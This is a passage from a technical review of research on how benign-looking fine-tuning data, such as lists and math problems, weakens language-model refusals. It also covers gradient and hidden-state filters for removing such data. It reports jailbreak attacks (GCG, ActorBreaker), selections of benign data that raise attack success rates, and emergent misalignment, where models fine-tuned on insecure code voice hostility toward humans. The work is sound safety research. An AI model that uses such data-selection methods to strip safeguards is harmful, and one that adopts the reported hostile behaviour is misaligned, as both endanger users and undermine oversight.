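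| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% ± 8.6 | 8.2% ± 5.0 |
| 100 selected by hidden states | 71.0% ± 2.0 | 31.8% ± 6.0 |
| 100 selected by gradients | 66.5% ± 5.5 | 53.3% ± 17.4 |
| Whole dataset | 34.6% ± 9.2 | 44.8% ± 8.2 |

The model's ASR was 0% before fine-tuning and 65.8% after fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples. One hundred harmless-looking examples from Alpaca could therefore raise ASR as much as 100 harmful ones. The whole-dataset figures are harder to compare because those runs used gentler training, with one epoch and batches of 128. Reddy and colleagues say gradient-based selection raised ASR to over 70%, but that figure comes from the hidden-state selection.

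The results here also depend on the judge. When He and colleagues counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, the ASR for the gradient selection from Alpaca was 95.8% instead of 66.5%, slightly ahead of hidden states at 94.6%. The gap between selected and random examples is large under either judge, but it is not settled which selection method works better on Alpaca.

Auditing depends just as much on whether the lowest-ranked examples are safe. He and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the 100 highest- and 100 lowest-scoring examples, with scores computed both with and without the safe references.

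| Dataset | References | Top 100 | Bottom 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Harmful only | 46.6% | 53.1% |
| Alpaca | Harmful and safe | 66.5% | 3.8% |
| Dolly | Harmful only | 4.9% | 47.9% |
| Dolly | Harmful and safe | 53.3% | 17.5% |

With harmful references alone, the ranking was useless on Alpaca and backwards on Dolly, where removing the top-ranked examples would have discarded some of the safest data and kept some of the worst. Adding the refusals corrected both rankings. This fits the explanation that the shared part of the gradients had been obscuring the difference between complying and refusing, but does not prove it.

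The Dolly ranking is still imperfect. Its bottom 100 examples gave an ASR of 17.5%, about twice that of random examples, though with a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference may be noise.

The choice of references also affects the results. With ten references about hate speech instead of illegal activities, the top 100 examples gave an ASR of 40.2% and the bottom 100 gave 11.1%. In separate tests, cutting the harmful references from ten to five lowered the ASR of the top 100 from 54.8% to 17.1%, close to that of random data. Taking gradients over five tokens instead of ten lowered it from 54.8% to 44.8%. He and colleagues report no spread for the tests of five references and five tokens, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain. Even so, an auditor would be wise to try several sets of references and check that they flag similar examples.

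These experiments show that training a model only on certain benign examples can break its refusals. He et al. did not test whether removing those examples from a large dataset would protect a model trained on the rest. Their results date from 2024 and concern models that are now old, though later work has tried the two-sided score as a filter on all of Tulu 3.

### Lists and mathematics

When He and colleagues read the selected examples, they found many lists and math problems. All the top Alpaca examples selected using hidden states had answers that were lists or bullet points, such as five ways to stay motivated. The examples selected using gradients were more varied. When the reference examples were about illegal activities, 45 of the top 100 Alpaca examples were requests for a list, and many others were requests for a sequence of steps or several items. When the reference examples were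 about hate speech, 32 of the top 100 were math problems or unit conversions, including a request to add 2 and 6. About half of the top Dolly examples had answers that began like a list, including instructions for brewing tea.

To check that these formats matter, He and colleagues used keywords such as "Give a list of" and "Calculate" to find list and math examples in Alpaca, then randomly picked 100 of each. They also took random examples of all kinds and rewrote the answers as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start.

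| 100 training examples from Alpaca | ASR |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% ± 8.6 |
| Random, with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% ± 5.4 |
| Random lists | 39.4% ± 7.0 |
| Random mathematics | 56.3% ± 10.0 |

The rewriting test is the study's best evidence about what makes an example risky, because it changes the format of the answers and keeps the questions the same. He and colleagues say that ASR doubled, but their figures show that it more than quadrupled. The result also explains why content filters have trouble with such data, since an answer about staying motivated contains nothing unsafe whether it is written as a paragraph or as five numbered tips.

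The gradient selection reached 66.5%, higher than random lists or random mathematics, so the score seems to detect more than format. An auditor also cannot simply delete every list and arithmetic problem, because users want models that can produce lists and do arithmetic. Rewriting some of the lists as prose might be a less drastic remedy, but the study tested only the reverse.

Selecting examples from the GSM8K mathematics problems tests the method within a single format. Fine-tuning on 100 random GSM8K examples raised the ASR of Llama 2 7B Chat to 41.0%, compared with 53.4% for the top 100 by gradient score and 19.4% for the bottom 100. Accuracy on test problems was 18.4% before fine-tuning, 21.0% after training on either the random or the top examples, and 19.2% after training on the bottom ones. The smaller gain from the bottom examples may not be a real difference, since all the gains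 are small and the standard deviations are 1.4 to 2.0 points.

Other experiments suggest that fine-tuning on mathematics is not always so risky. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on GSM8K. Its accuracy rose from 25.5% to 41.7%, a much larger gain, while ASR rose only from 1.5% to 3.3%. The two studies used different harmful requests, different judges and probably different training settings. He and colleagues trained in small batches, and found that the top GSM8K examples did much less harm in batches of 50 than in batches of 10 or 20. In the 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues on Alpaca, small batches and high learning rates also led to higher ASR. A ranking may therefore identify the riskier examples without showing how much risk there is.

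### Gradients compared with hidden states

He and colleagues conclude that gradient selection takes more compute than hidden-state selection but is "more stable and transferable across datasets". The strongest support for this comes from GSM8K, where the hidden-state ranking was backwards. Its top 100 examples gave an ASR of 18.3%, while its bottom 100 gave 47.3%. The two-sided gradient score ranked the riskier examples on top in all three datasets.

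One possible reason is that hidden states mainly reflected format. In Alpaca, searching for answers that resemble a harmful set of instructions turns up lists, which happen to be risky training data. In GSM8K, every answer is a worked calculation, so format does little to distinguish risky examples from the rest.

On Dolly, the gradient selection gave an ASR 21.5 points higher than the hidden-state selection. Across five runs, the standard deviations were 17.4 for gradients and 6.0 for hidden states, so the standard error of the difference is about 8 points. Gradients were probably better, but the advantage could be anywhere from almost nothing to 40 points. Each method's runs all used the same 100 selected examples, so their spread reflects the randomness of training and doesn't measure how much the result would change with a slightly different pool.

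The evidence is even weaker when a different model is trained on the selected data. He et al. fine-tuned three other models on the examples they had selected with Llama 2 7B Chat.

| Model trained | Dataset | Random | Hidden states | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | Alpaca | 28.8% | 71.8% | 61.8% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | Dolly | 19.7% | 63.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Chat | Alpaca | 25.9% | 57.0% | 43.3% |
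| Gemma 7B Instruct | Alpaca | 34.2% | 49.3% | 48.8% |

Both kinds of selection transferred, which is useful to an auditor who does not have the weights of the model that will train on the data. Hidden-state selections did at least as well as gradient selections in every row except the second, where they were only 1.2 points behind. In that row, the same 100 hidden-state examples that gave 31.8% on Llama 2 7B gave 63.1% on Llama 2 13B, so the hidden-state selection did contain risky data. The advantage of gradients on Dolly may have depended as much on how the 7B model happened to respond to training as on the quality of the selection.

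The two methods also differ in more than their representation. The hidden-state method takes the final-layer activation at the last token of a response and looks for the nearest candidates to each harmful reference. Unlike the gradient method, it uses no refusals and no averages. With harmful references alone, gradients gave 46.6% on Alpaca and 4.9% on Dolly, well below the 71.0% and 31.8% for hidden states. Much of the improvement that the study attributes to gradients may therefore come from the safe references. He and colleagues did not try scoring hidden states against both harmful and safe references, which would have needed no backward pass. *DataShield* later built a filter on a similar idea, using the difference between a model's activations on compliant answers and on refusals.

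### Why these examples weaken refusals

He et al. offer two tentative explanations for why benign examples do harm. One is that their gradients point in roughly the same direction as those of harmful examples. The average cosine similarity with the harmful gradients was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K and −0.04 for random examples. The averages for five random samples varied by only about 0.003, so the gap is too large to be noise.

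Similarity to harmful examples cannot be the whole explanation, though, because it failed to rank the data when used alone. The Alpaca examples least similar to the harmful references gave an ASR of 53.1%, higher than random lists did. The direction of an example's gradient relative to refusals must also matter.

The other explanation is that fine-tuning changes the first few tokens of the response. A model fine-tuned on lists may begin its answer to a harmful request with "1." instead of "I'm sorry", and then continue from there. Most of the answers that He and colleagues print from their fine-tuned models are numbered lists, which fits this explanation. Math data could have a similar effect, because its answers tend to start with a number or a calculation.

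There is good evidence that refusals depend heavily on these first tokens. In their 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests. The base version of Llama 2 7B, which has had no safety training, had an ASR of 68.6%. When they forced it to begin every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", its ASR fell to 2.1%. Since a few opening words made an unsafe model look safe, training that displaces those words could plausibly undo a refusal.

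Qi and colleagues also tested this directly by changing the training loss. The new loss strongly limits how far the probabilities of the first five response tokens can move from those of the original model, and limits later tokens only weakly. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on Samsum, a set of dialogues to summarise, raised its ASR from 1.5% to 23.4% with the ordinary loss but only to 3.2% with the new one, and summary quality was almost the same. Because this test intervenes on the first tokens, it is stronger evidence than a correlation, and it supports the decision to compute gradients on the first ten tokens.

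Two papers from 2026 report correlations consistent with this. *DataShield* compared models fine-tuned on high-risk and low-risk benign examples, and found that the high-risk ones changed the model's predictions most at the start of its answers. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* tracked Qwen2.5 7B as it trained on mathematics mixed with harmful examples, and found that the model's confidence in tokens that signal a refusal fell as its safety declined. That experiment used openly harmful data, so it bears less directly on benign examples.

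In 2023, Qi and colleagues proposed two broader causes: that fine-tuning makes the model forget its safety training, and that training a model to be helpful works against its refusals. More recent experiments make outright forgetting unlikely. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 100 benign examples, which severely damaged their refusals. Training on ten safety examples then brought ASR back to 0%. In one version of the Llama model, forcing answers to start with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% without any training. The model evidently could still refuse, but no longer started to do so by itself.

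Guo and colleagues also challenge the idea that a few bad examples cause the loss of safety. They ranked the examples in Alpaca by gradient similarity to harmful data, then fine-tuned three versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on either the 100 least similar examples or 100 random ones. Two of the versions had already received extra safety training.

| Version of the model | 100 random examples | 100 least similar to harmful data |
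|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 52.7% |
| Extra training on 256 safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% |
| Extra training on about 10,000 safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% |

Choosing the least similar examples reduced the damage but left ASR above 50% each time. Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient direction affects how badly safety degrades, but that safety can collapse without any especially risky examples. But their ranking used only harmful references. He and colleagues had already found that the lowest-ranked examples are unsafe under such a ranking, with an almost identical ASR of 53.1% on Llama 2, and that adding refusals to the references reduced this to 3.8%. The table therefore doesn't show whether ranking with both kinds of reference would find safe examples for Llama 3.1.

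Fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples gave an ASR of 13.0% on Llama 2 7B Chat but 76.2% on Llama 3.1 8B, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. The harmful requests and the judge were different, but that is unlikely to explain a 63-point gap. If typical examples do this much damage, removing the worst ones can give only limited protection.

How a developer trains the model may then matter more than which examples they remove. Training on the 100 examples also lowered the standard Llama 3.1 model's MMLU score from 68.6 to 55.0, which suggests that the training damaged more than the model's safety. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA instead of updating all the parameters, training on 100 Alpaca examples left the MMLU score at 68.2 and ASR at 2.4%, below its starting level of 6.2%. But after LoRA training on 5,000 examples, ASR was 44.8%.

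## Filtering large fine-tuning datasets for safety

He et al. showed that a model stops refusing many harmful requests when it trains only on the riskiest benign examples. A developer with a large dataset instead needs to know whether removing such examples makes a model trained on the rest safer. To test this, the developer chooses a target set of unsafe responses, scores every candidate by its similarity to them, and removes the highest-scoring fraction. The developer then trains a model on the remaining data and measures its safety and general abilities.

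Filtering can go wrong at each step. With a target set about drugs and weapons, the filter may miss data that makes a model worse at handling self-harm. The score may reflect a target's topic instead of its effect, so that the filter discards refusals of bomb requests along with instructions for making bombs. The fraction to remove is also hard to choose, because a large fraction will consist mostly of harmless examples, some of which may teach the model to refuse.

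Retraining needs a control with the same number of examples removed at random, because a smaller dataset can mean fewer training steps, which may damage refusals less regardless of which examples are removed. The final evaluation has to measure over-refusal as well as the attack success rate (ASR).

### Finding openly unsafe examples

Some datasets contain plainly unsafe examples, such as chat logs in which a jailbroken model complied with a harmful request. Developers usually find these with a moderation classifier, a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* that such classifiers take a lot of compute to train and recognise only a fixed list of harms. Their method, DABUF, traces unsafe behaviour to training examples by similarity, so a developer can look for a new kind of harm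 just by changing the target examples. Pan and colleagues used it to find jailbreaks and gender bias.

Unsafe examples are very rare in this setting. The pools in the two jailbreak tests each had about 41,800 examples, of which 97 (0.23%) were unsafe in one and 65 (0.16%) in the other, although the paper gives the share as below 0.025%.

Long responses make the search harder because most of their tokens have nothing to do with harm. Suppose that each token that makes a response unsafe has gradient (1, 0), and each neutral token, such as "the" or "then", has gradient (0, 0.2). A ten-token response with five unsafe tokens has a total gradient of (5, 1). A hundred-token response with five unsafe tokens has a total of (5, 19), which points mostly in the neutral direction. If the long response is the target, a harmless essay with gradient (0, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with it, while the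 short unsafe response has only 0.44, so the filter would remove the essay first.

The latest version of the paper, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, focuses on this problem. It reduces the influence of neutral tokens in both the training examples and the targets. In the invented case, dropping the neutral tokens from the long target would leave (5, 0), and the ranking would be correct. The same change works for hidden states as well as gradients, because both are averaged over many tokens. With this change, the method was better at finding jailbreaks and gender bias than existing detectors, most of which are based on moderation classifiers. He and colleagues use only the first ten tokens of a response, which is a cruder way to limit the same dilution.

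Jiao and colleagues tested whether better detection leads to a safer model. For each method, they removed the 30 examples it ranked as most unsafe and retrained the model on the rest. Removing the examples picked by LESS improved safety more than removing those picked by WildGuard, a moderation classifier they chose for its strong overall performance. They tested this in one of the benchmark's settings and averaged the scores over five inference runs, which reduces the effect of random variation in the model's answers but not in its training.

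These tests favour classifiers in one respect, because a careful reader could recognise the unsafe examples from their text. Gradients should have a larger advantage when the text gives no sign of harm.

### SafeTulu

Reddy and colleagues used SimpleLoRIF to remove benign-looking data that weakens refusals from Tulu 3. Their 43,469 target responses came from SafeRLHF, a public dataset of prompts and safety-labeled responses. They removed the 20% of Tulu 3 examples whose gradients, computed with Qwen3 0.6B, were most similar to those of the targets. The remaining examples, about 751,000, form the SafeTulu dataset. All six authors work at DatologyAI, a data curation company, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

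They compared SafeTulu with the full dataset and with three other ways of removing 20% of the data: at random, by a language model's ratings (Qwen3 8B), and by He and colleagues' two-sided gradient score. They trained each model with three different random seeds. The main safety test was Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that uses the model's gradients to find tokens that make it likely to comply when they are added to a harmful request. The table gives ASR in per cent, with standard errors.

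| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 ± 0.7 | 38.0 ± 1.5 | 48.3 ± 0.3 | 11.7 ± 0.3 |
| 20% removed at random | 52.0 ± 2.1 | 40.0 ± 0.6 | 48.0 ± 1.0 | 9.7 ± 0.7 |
| 20% removed by language model judge | 47.3 ± 1.2 | 39.0 ± 1.6 | 46.3 ± 2.3 | 8.7 ± 0.7 |
| 20% removed by He and colleagues' score | 46.3 ± 2.6 | 35.3 ± 2.0 | 49.0 ± 1.2 | 9.3 ± 0.7 |
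| SafeTulu | 37.0 ± 1.5 | 30.3 ± 0.3 | 41.3 ± 2.4 | 7.0 ± 0.6 |

The paper's main claim is that SafeTulu lowers GCG's success rate by up to 22%. This is the relative reduction for Qwen, whose rate fell from 47.7% to 37.0%, or 10.7 percentage points. The relative reductions are 20% for Llama 3.2 1B and 14% for Olmo. For the 8B model the relative reduction is 40%, but that is only 4.7 points, and removing examples at random lowered the rate by 2.0 points. Random removal did not help the three small models, so their gains came from the choice of which examples to remove.

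SafeTulu had the lowest ASR on all four models, which is unlikely to be luck. However, the standard errors understate the real uncertainty because they only reflect differences between training runs. The harmful requests come from JailbreakBench, which has 100 of them, and a different 100 could have given somewhat different rates. The table shows that SafeTulu is safer to train on than Tulu 3, but without results for the models before fine-tuning, it doesn't show how much Tulu 3 reduced their safety.

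A second attack, ActorBreaker, starts with innocent questions about people, objects or documents connected with the harmful request, then steers the model towards the harmful answer over several turns. SafeTulu again had the lowest ASR on every model, at 36.3% for Qwen, 39.7% for Llama 3.2 1B, 43.3% for Olmo and 37.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. These were 2.7 to 6.0 points lower than with random removal, with standard errors of up to 2.7 points on the individual ASRs. With SafeTulu, the 8B model's ASR was 7.0% under GCG but more than five times as high under ActorBreaker, which is a reason not to rely on one attack when evaluating safety.

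### How fair the comparisons were

The language model judge was a weaker baseline than it appears. It rated every example for safety from 0 to 5, and Reddy and colleagues removed the worst-rated 20%, breaking ties at random. This removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven subsets with very different content, including mathematics, code, tables and science. Such even rates would arise if the judge gave nearly all of these examples the same score and the random tie-break chose among them. In that case, only about 5% of Tulu 3 scored worse than the tied group, and nearly three-quarters of the removals were random.

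Results at other removal fractions fit this explanation. For Llama 3.2 1B, ASR was as follows.

| Share of Tulu 3 removed | By the judge | By gradients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% ± 1.5 | 38.0% ± 1.5 |
| 5% | 36.3% ± 1.9 | 35.0% ± 1.5 |
| 10% | 35.0% ± 1.5 | 33.7% ± 1.2 |
| 20% | 39.0% ± 1.6 | 30.3% ± 0.3 |
| 40% | 43.0% ± 2.5 | 39.0% ± 0.6 |

The difference between the two filters was within noise at 5% and 10%. It exceeded noise only at 20%, where the judge may have run out of examples it could tell apart. Reddy and colleagues fairly conclude that gradients find a larger pool of harmful data than the judge does. But the judge was scoring texts on whether they were suitable for a general audience. A judge with a finer scale, or one asked how an example might affect a model's refusals, could have done better.

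The comparison with He and colleagues' method is harder to interpret because the two gradient filters differ. SafeTulu's score uses only unsafe responses and groups them into clusters, so a candidate can match one kind of harm without resembling the average of them all. He and colleagues' two-sided score also uses safe responses. In this test, those came from SafeRLHF and were not necessarily refusals, unlike the safe references that He and colleagues used.

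SafeTulu's success is surprising because He and colleagues had found that using only harmful references gave a useless ranking on Alpaca and a reversed one on Dolly. The reason may be clustering, the much larger target set, or some property of Tulu 3. Testing SafeTulu's method with one change at a time would settle this. Until then, the result is better evidence for this particular filter than for leaving out safe references in general.

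### Effects on ability and refusals

SafeTulu had little effect on general ability. Reddy and colleagues tested the models on instruction following, mathematics, coding, and general and medical knowledge. Compared with training on the full dataset, the changes for Llama 3.1 8B ranged from a loss of 1.0 point on grade-school mathematics to a gain of 2.3 points on MMLU-Pro. Scores for the other Llama model and Olmo changed by no more than 1.5 points.

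Most of Qwen's apparent gain from filtering has nothing to do with which examples the filter removed. Its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 37.2 with the full dataset to 46.1 with filtering, but random removal raised it to 45.2. Its score on a set of harder mathematics problems rose from 26.3 to 32.7 with filtering and to 31.2 with random removal. The standard error of the IFEval score was 7.4 points with the full dataset, compared with 0.7 for random removal, so one or more of the three runs on the full data probably went badly.

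Over-refusal was high throughout, with models refusing between 48% and 74% of the requests in ORBench, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful. Compared with the full dataset, SafeTulu changed the rate by less than 4 points on every model and lowered it on three of the four. But it gave higher rates than random removal on three models, most clearly on Llama 3.2 1B (67.1% versus 61.6%). On the same model, He and colleagues' score gave an over-refusal rate of only 55.7%, but a GCG success rate 5 points above SafeTulu's. A developer who wants to limit over-refusal as well as harmful responses might prefer that model.

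### What the filter removed

Tulu 3 combines many smaller datasets, and the gradient filter removed very different shares of them. It removed 7.9% of NuminaMath, a set of mathematics problems with worked solutions, and 19.4% of a set of grade-school problems. It also removed 39.4% of WildJailbreak and 41.0% of WildGuardMix, two sources of safety training data. The removed examples that Reddy and colleagues print include a refusal to help someone share non-consensual pornography.

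A filter that compares gradients only with harmful references would likely make this mistake, because a refusal shares its topic and its prompt with the harmful response. Removing 40% of the data may also have brought ASR back above its starting point because the filter had by then probably discarded much of the data that teaches the model to refuse. Developers could score known safety data separately or exempt it from removal, and the researchers' online tool would make both options easy to test.

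Reddy and colleagues then looked within each subset for features that were more common among removed examples. In NuminaMath, the filter removed solutions containing a Python error message at 1.71 times the subset's overall rate. In PersonaHub, a set of synthetic tasks, it removed requests to write a Python function at 1.74 times the overall rate, and problems that use calculus or differential equations at about half the overall rate. In a set of grade-school-style problems, it tended to remove stories in which a quantity changes through a series of simple sums and to keep problems that set up an equation.

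The researchers suggest that failed code execution and narrative arithmetic may be overlooked sources of harm, but the removal rates give reason for doubt. The filter removed only 7.9% of NuminaMath. At 1.71 times that rate, it would remove about 13.5% of solutions with an error message, still well below the 20% average for Tulu 3. The rate for requests to write a Python function is also below average, at about 16%. By the filter's scores, both kinds of example are therefore safer than a typical one. These features separate riskier from safer examples within subsets that the filter scores as fairly safe.

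Another suggestion is that direct answers teach a model to comply at once, while answers that reason at length do not. Some of the evidence fits. For example, the filter removed a greeting answered with an offer of help. But in CodeAlpaca, a set of coding tasks, the filter more often removed long discussions of software architecture and kept answers with runnable code. Reddy and colleagues call all these patterns suggestive and make no causal claim. A direct test would be to delete only the solutions with error messages, retrain, and see whether ASR falls.

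### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a more extreme case of training data causing harm that looks unrelated to it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code without warning the user could also make it give malicious advice and express hostile views about humans. Reddy and colleagues asked whether gradients reveal the connection between the code and the hostility.

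They took two models that others had fine-tuned on insecure code, one based on Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and the other on Mistral Small 24B. They asked each model questions unrelated to code and kept the answers that were clearly misaligned. They then scored 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by their average gradient similarity to those answers. The table gives the AUC for telling the two kinds of code apart.

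| Model that supplies gradients | Source of harmful answers | After training on insecure code | Before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.865 | 0.431 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.832 | 0.502 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.604 | 0.552 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.247 | 0.535 |

The signal is strong in the fine-tuned Mistral model and weak in the fine-tuned Qwen model. Gradients from Mistral also work on Qwen's harmful answers, but gradients from Qwen fail badly on Mistral's. At an AUC of 0.247, secure code scored higher than insecure code in about three-quarters of pairs, so a filter based on these scores would tend to remove secure code first.

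The last column matters most to a developer who wants to filter data before training, because no misaligned model exists yet. Gradients from the original models were close to useless, and larger models did little better. Among untuned Qwen2.5-Coder models, the AUC rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion. The method is therefore more promising for investigating a model that is already misaligned.

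Even there, some of the difference in gradients behind the high AUC could come from familiarity, because the fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones. Repeating the test with a model fine-tuned on the secure code would help separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of the code being insecure.

SafeTulu also used gradients from a model that had not been fine-tuned on the data, and it worked on other model families. Reddy and colleagues suggest that ordinary training data is easier to link to general unsafe behaviour than insecure code is to hostility. This is plausible, since a model complies with the user both when it answers a harmful request unsafely and when it helps with an innocent one.

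*Concept Influence*, a study published by FAR.AI, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on four datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including insecure code and bad medical advice. It then removed the examples that each attribution method rated most influential and retrained the model. Filtering with a method that used the model's internal representation of a concept reduced misaligned behaviour the most on all four datasets. Approximations that needed less compute often matched influence functions.

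### Filtering by the size of the gradient

The filters so far compare only the directions of gradients. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead measure only the length of each gradient, so they need no harmful or safe reference examples. They hypothesize that a long gradient marks an example whose answer is very different from what the safety-trained model would produce, and that training on it pulls the model back towards its behaviour from before safety training.

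They first fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a fifth of the dataset, chosen in three ways. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on the harmful requests in AdvBench.

| Training data | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Longest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Gradients closest to the median length | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The practical method selects data during training. For each batch, it drops examples with unusually high or low loss, computes the gradients of the rest, and trains on the examples whose gradient lengths are closest to the median. Because it uses the current model, it can account for changes in the gradients that a score computed once would not reflect. Bach and colleagues report that it increases training compute by 51%.

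They tested it on four tasks in sequence: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Averaged over the stages of training, ASR for Qwen2.5 7B was 36.7% with all the data, 31.1% with a random fifth of each batch and 10.2% with their selection. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 44.2%, 31.9% and 18.3%. Compared with the random selection, average task performance rose by 2 points for Qwen and changed by less than half a point for Llama. The random selection is the fairer comparison because it uses the same amount of data, and ASR is still much lower with their selection.

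Response length could explain much of this result. Short responses tend to have large gradients, as Xia and colleagues found in the LESS pool. If the token gradients point in unrelated directions, the norm of their average is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ for a response of $T$ tokens. A one-word answer would then have a gradient ten times as large as that of a hundred-word answer, even if neither conflicts with safety training. Bach and colleagues describe their high-gradient examples as mostly classification and closed question answering, where the answers are short and the safety-trained model would have written more.

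Short answers may still be harmful to train on. A model that learns to answer "Paris" without preamble may also learn to skip the words that begin a refusal. If so, a developer could sort examples by length instead of computing gradients. Comparing large-gradient and median-gradient examples of equal length would show whether gradients provide information that length doesn't.

Bach and colleagues have evidence that large training steps are not the whole cause. When they clipped the gradients, which limits their length without removing any examples, ASR for Qwen2.5 fell only from 36.7% to 31.2%. This test is weaker than it looks because they trained with a version of Adam, whose steps barely change when all the gradients shrink.

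Selecting the examples with the shortest gradients preserved safety even better, which suggests that the lowest-risk data is the data the model has the least to learn from. On the four-task sequence, this selection gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 8.4% for Qwen2.5 and 13.3% for Llama 3.1, and lowered task performance by 0.8 and 1.9 points, respectively.

### Filters that use hidden states or losses

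*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) introduced LARF, a filter based on hidden states. LARF scales the activations of each layer up or down and measures how the model's answers change on requests it tends to refuse too often. The layers with the largest effect are the most sensitive to safety. LARF then ranks the training examples by how much more their activations in those layers resemble those of unsafe reference examples than those of safe ones.

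*DataShield* finds a direction instead. It takes 100 harmful requests, each with a compliant answer and a refusal, and subtracts the average activation of the refusals from that of the compliant answers. The result is a compliance vector $v$. A training example's score is

$$s(z) = \left(\bar h(z) - h_{\text{prompt}}(z)\right) \cdot v$$

where $\bar h(z)$ is the average activation over the response and $h_{\text{prompt}}(z)$ is the activation at the last token of the prompt. The second term stands in for the answer that the model would have given before fine-tuning, which would take much longer to generate. A high score therefore means that the training response is more compliant than the model's own would have been. The method uses only the layer where $v$ best separates compliant answers from refusals, which was layer 14 in two Llama models and layer 19 in Qwen2.5 7B.

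SEAL, a method by Shen and colleagues, treats filtering as two optimisation problems, one inside the other. The inner problem trains a model on the fine-tuning data with a weight $w_i$ on each example $z_i$. The outer problem chooses the weights so that this model has a low loss on a separate set of safe examples:

$$\min_w \; L_{\text{safe}}(\theta^*(w)) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i w_i\, \ell(\theta; z_i)$$

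If the inner training reaches an exact minimum, the influence-function formula, which includes an inverse Hessian, gives the effect of slightly raising $w_i$. SEAL avoids this computation by training one model to balance safety with the task and another on the task alone, then comparing their losses on each example. If the balanced model's loss is much higher on an example, learning that example probably conflicts with safety, so SEAL lowers its rank.

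*DataShield* compared these methods on Alpaca and Dolly with Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. It also tested Llama Guard, a moderation classifier, and GradSafe, which pairs each prompt with the answer "Sure" and compares the resulting gradients on a small set of safety-critical parameters. The table shows average ASR on DirectHarm4, a set of plainly harmful requests. The first two columns are averages over all six pairs of model and dataset. The last column is for training on 10,000 examples with the riskiest 20% removed.

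| Method | Signal | Riskiest 1,000 only | Safest 1,000 only | Riskiest 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, or no filter | – | 29.1% | 29.1% | 56.9% |
| Llama Guard | Text | 55.3% | 39.7% | – |
| GradSafe | Gradients | 44.1% | 44.9% | 53.6% |
| He and colleagues | Gradients | 57.4% | 30.0% | 50.4% |
| SEAL | Losses | 37.4% | 37.4% | 39.1% |
| LARF | Hidden states | 62.4% | 5.9% | 34.9% |
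| DataShield | Hidden states | 69.3% | 3.0% | 30.1% |

The last column leaves out Dolly for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 because some published results are duplicated between the two models. GradSafe has the same three results for both, to two decimal places, and the results of He and colleagues' method on one model are identical to those without any filter on the other. SEAL's riskiest and safest examples also gave exactly the same ASR in 16 of 18 tests, which would almost never happen with separate training runs. These duplicates look like copying errors, so SEAL's place in the ranking is unreliable.

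Despite these doubts, hidden-state filters work much better than the older gradient methods. Both could find risky examples, but only the hidden-state filters could find safe ones. On average, the examples ranked safest by He and colleagues' score did as much damage as random ones, and on Dolly they did more. This matters for filtering because the developer trains on the examples that the method rates as safe.

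The very low ASR after training on LARF's and DataShield's safest examples may be due to refusals in those examples. The original models had an average ASR of 11.1%, so this training made them refuse more than before. Alpaca and Dolly contain some refusals, which He and colleagues had removed before ranking the data. A method that looks for the opposite of compliance would rank any refusals left in the data as safest. The low ASR would then show that the filter can find refusals, which a keyword search can also do.

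No filter restored the original level of safety on average. With DataShield's filter, ASR was still nearly three times that of the original models. For Llama 3 on Dolly, it was 60.0%, compared with 12.75% before fine-tuning. The comparison lacks a run with 20% of the data removed at random, so some of the improvement may come from training on less data.

Preference data can also be filtered with hidden states. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* studied how DPO made OLMo 2 7B more likely to comply with certain harmful requests that came with a distractor. It represented this change in behaviour and each training example as activation vectors, matched them by cosine similarity, and then edited the dataset and retrained the model to check that the matched examples were responsible.

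### Compute needed by each filter

*DataShield* criticises gradient methods and SEAL for the amount of compute they need, but its filter runs on a much larger model than SimpleLoRIF does. Computing the activations at layer 14 of a 32-layer, eight-billion-parameter model takes less than half a forward pass, or about 7 billion operations per token. SafeTulu's gradients took about 1.5 billion.

LARF also needs its layer tests, but only once for each model, so they add little to the total compute when the dataset is large. SEAL needs the most compute, because it has to train two models and a ranker on the data before the developer's own training run begins. Bach and colleagues' method falls between the two, but it repeats its computation in every training run, whereas the other filters can produce a dataset that many developers reuse.

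### Why the rankings disagree

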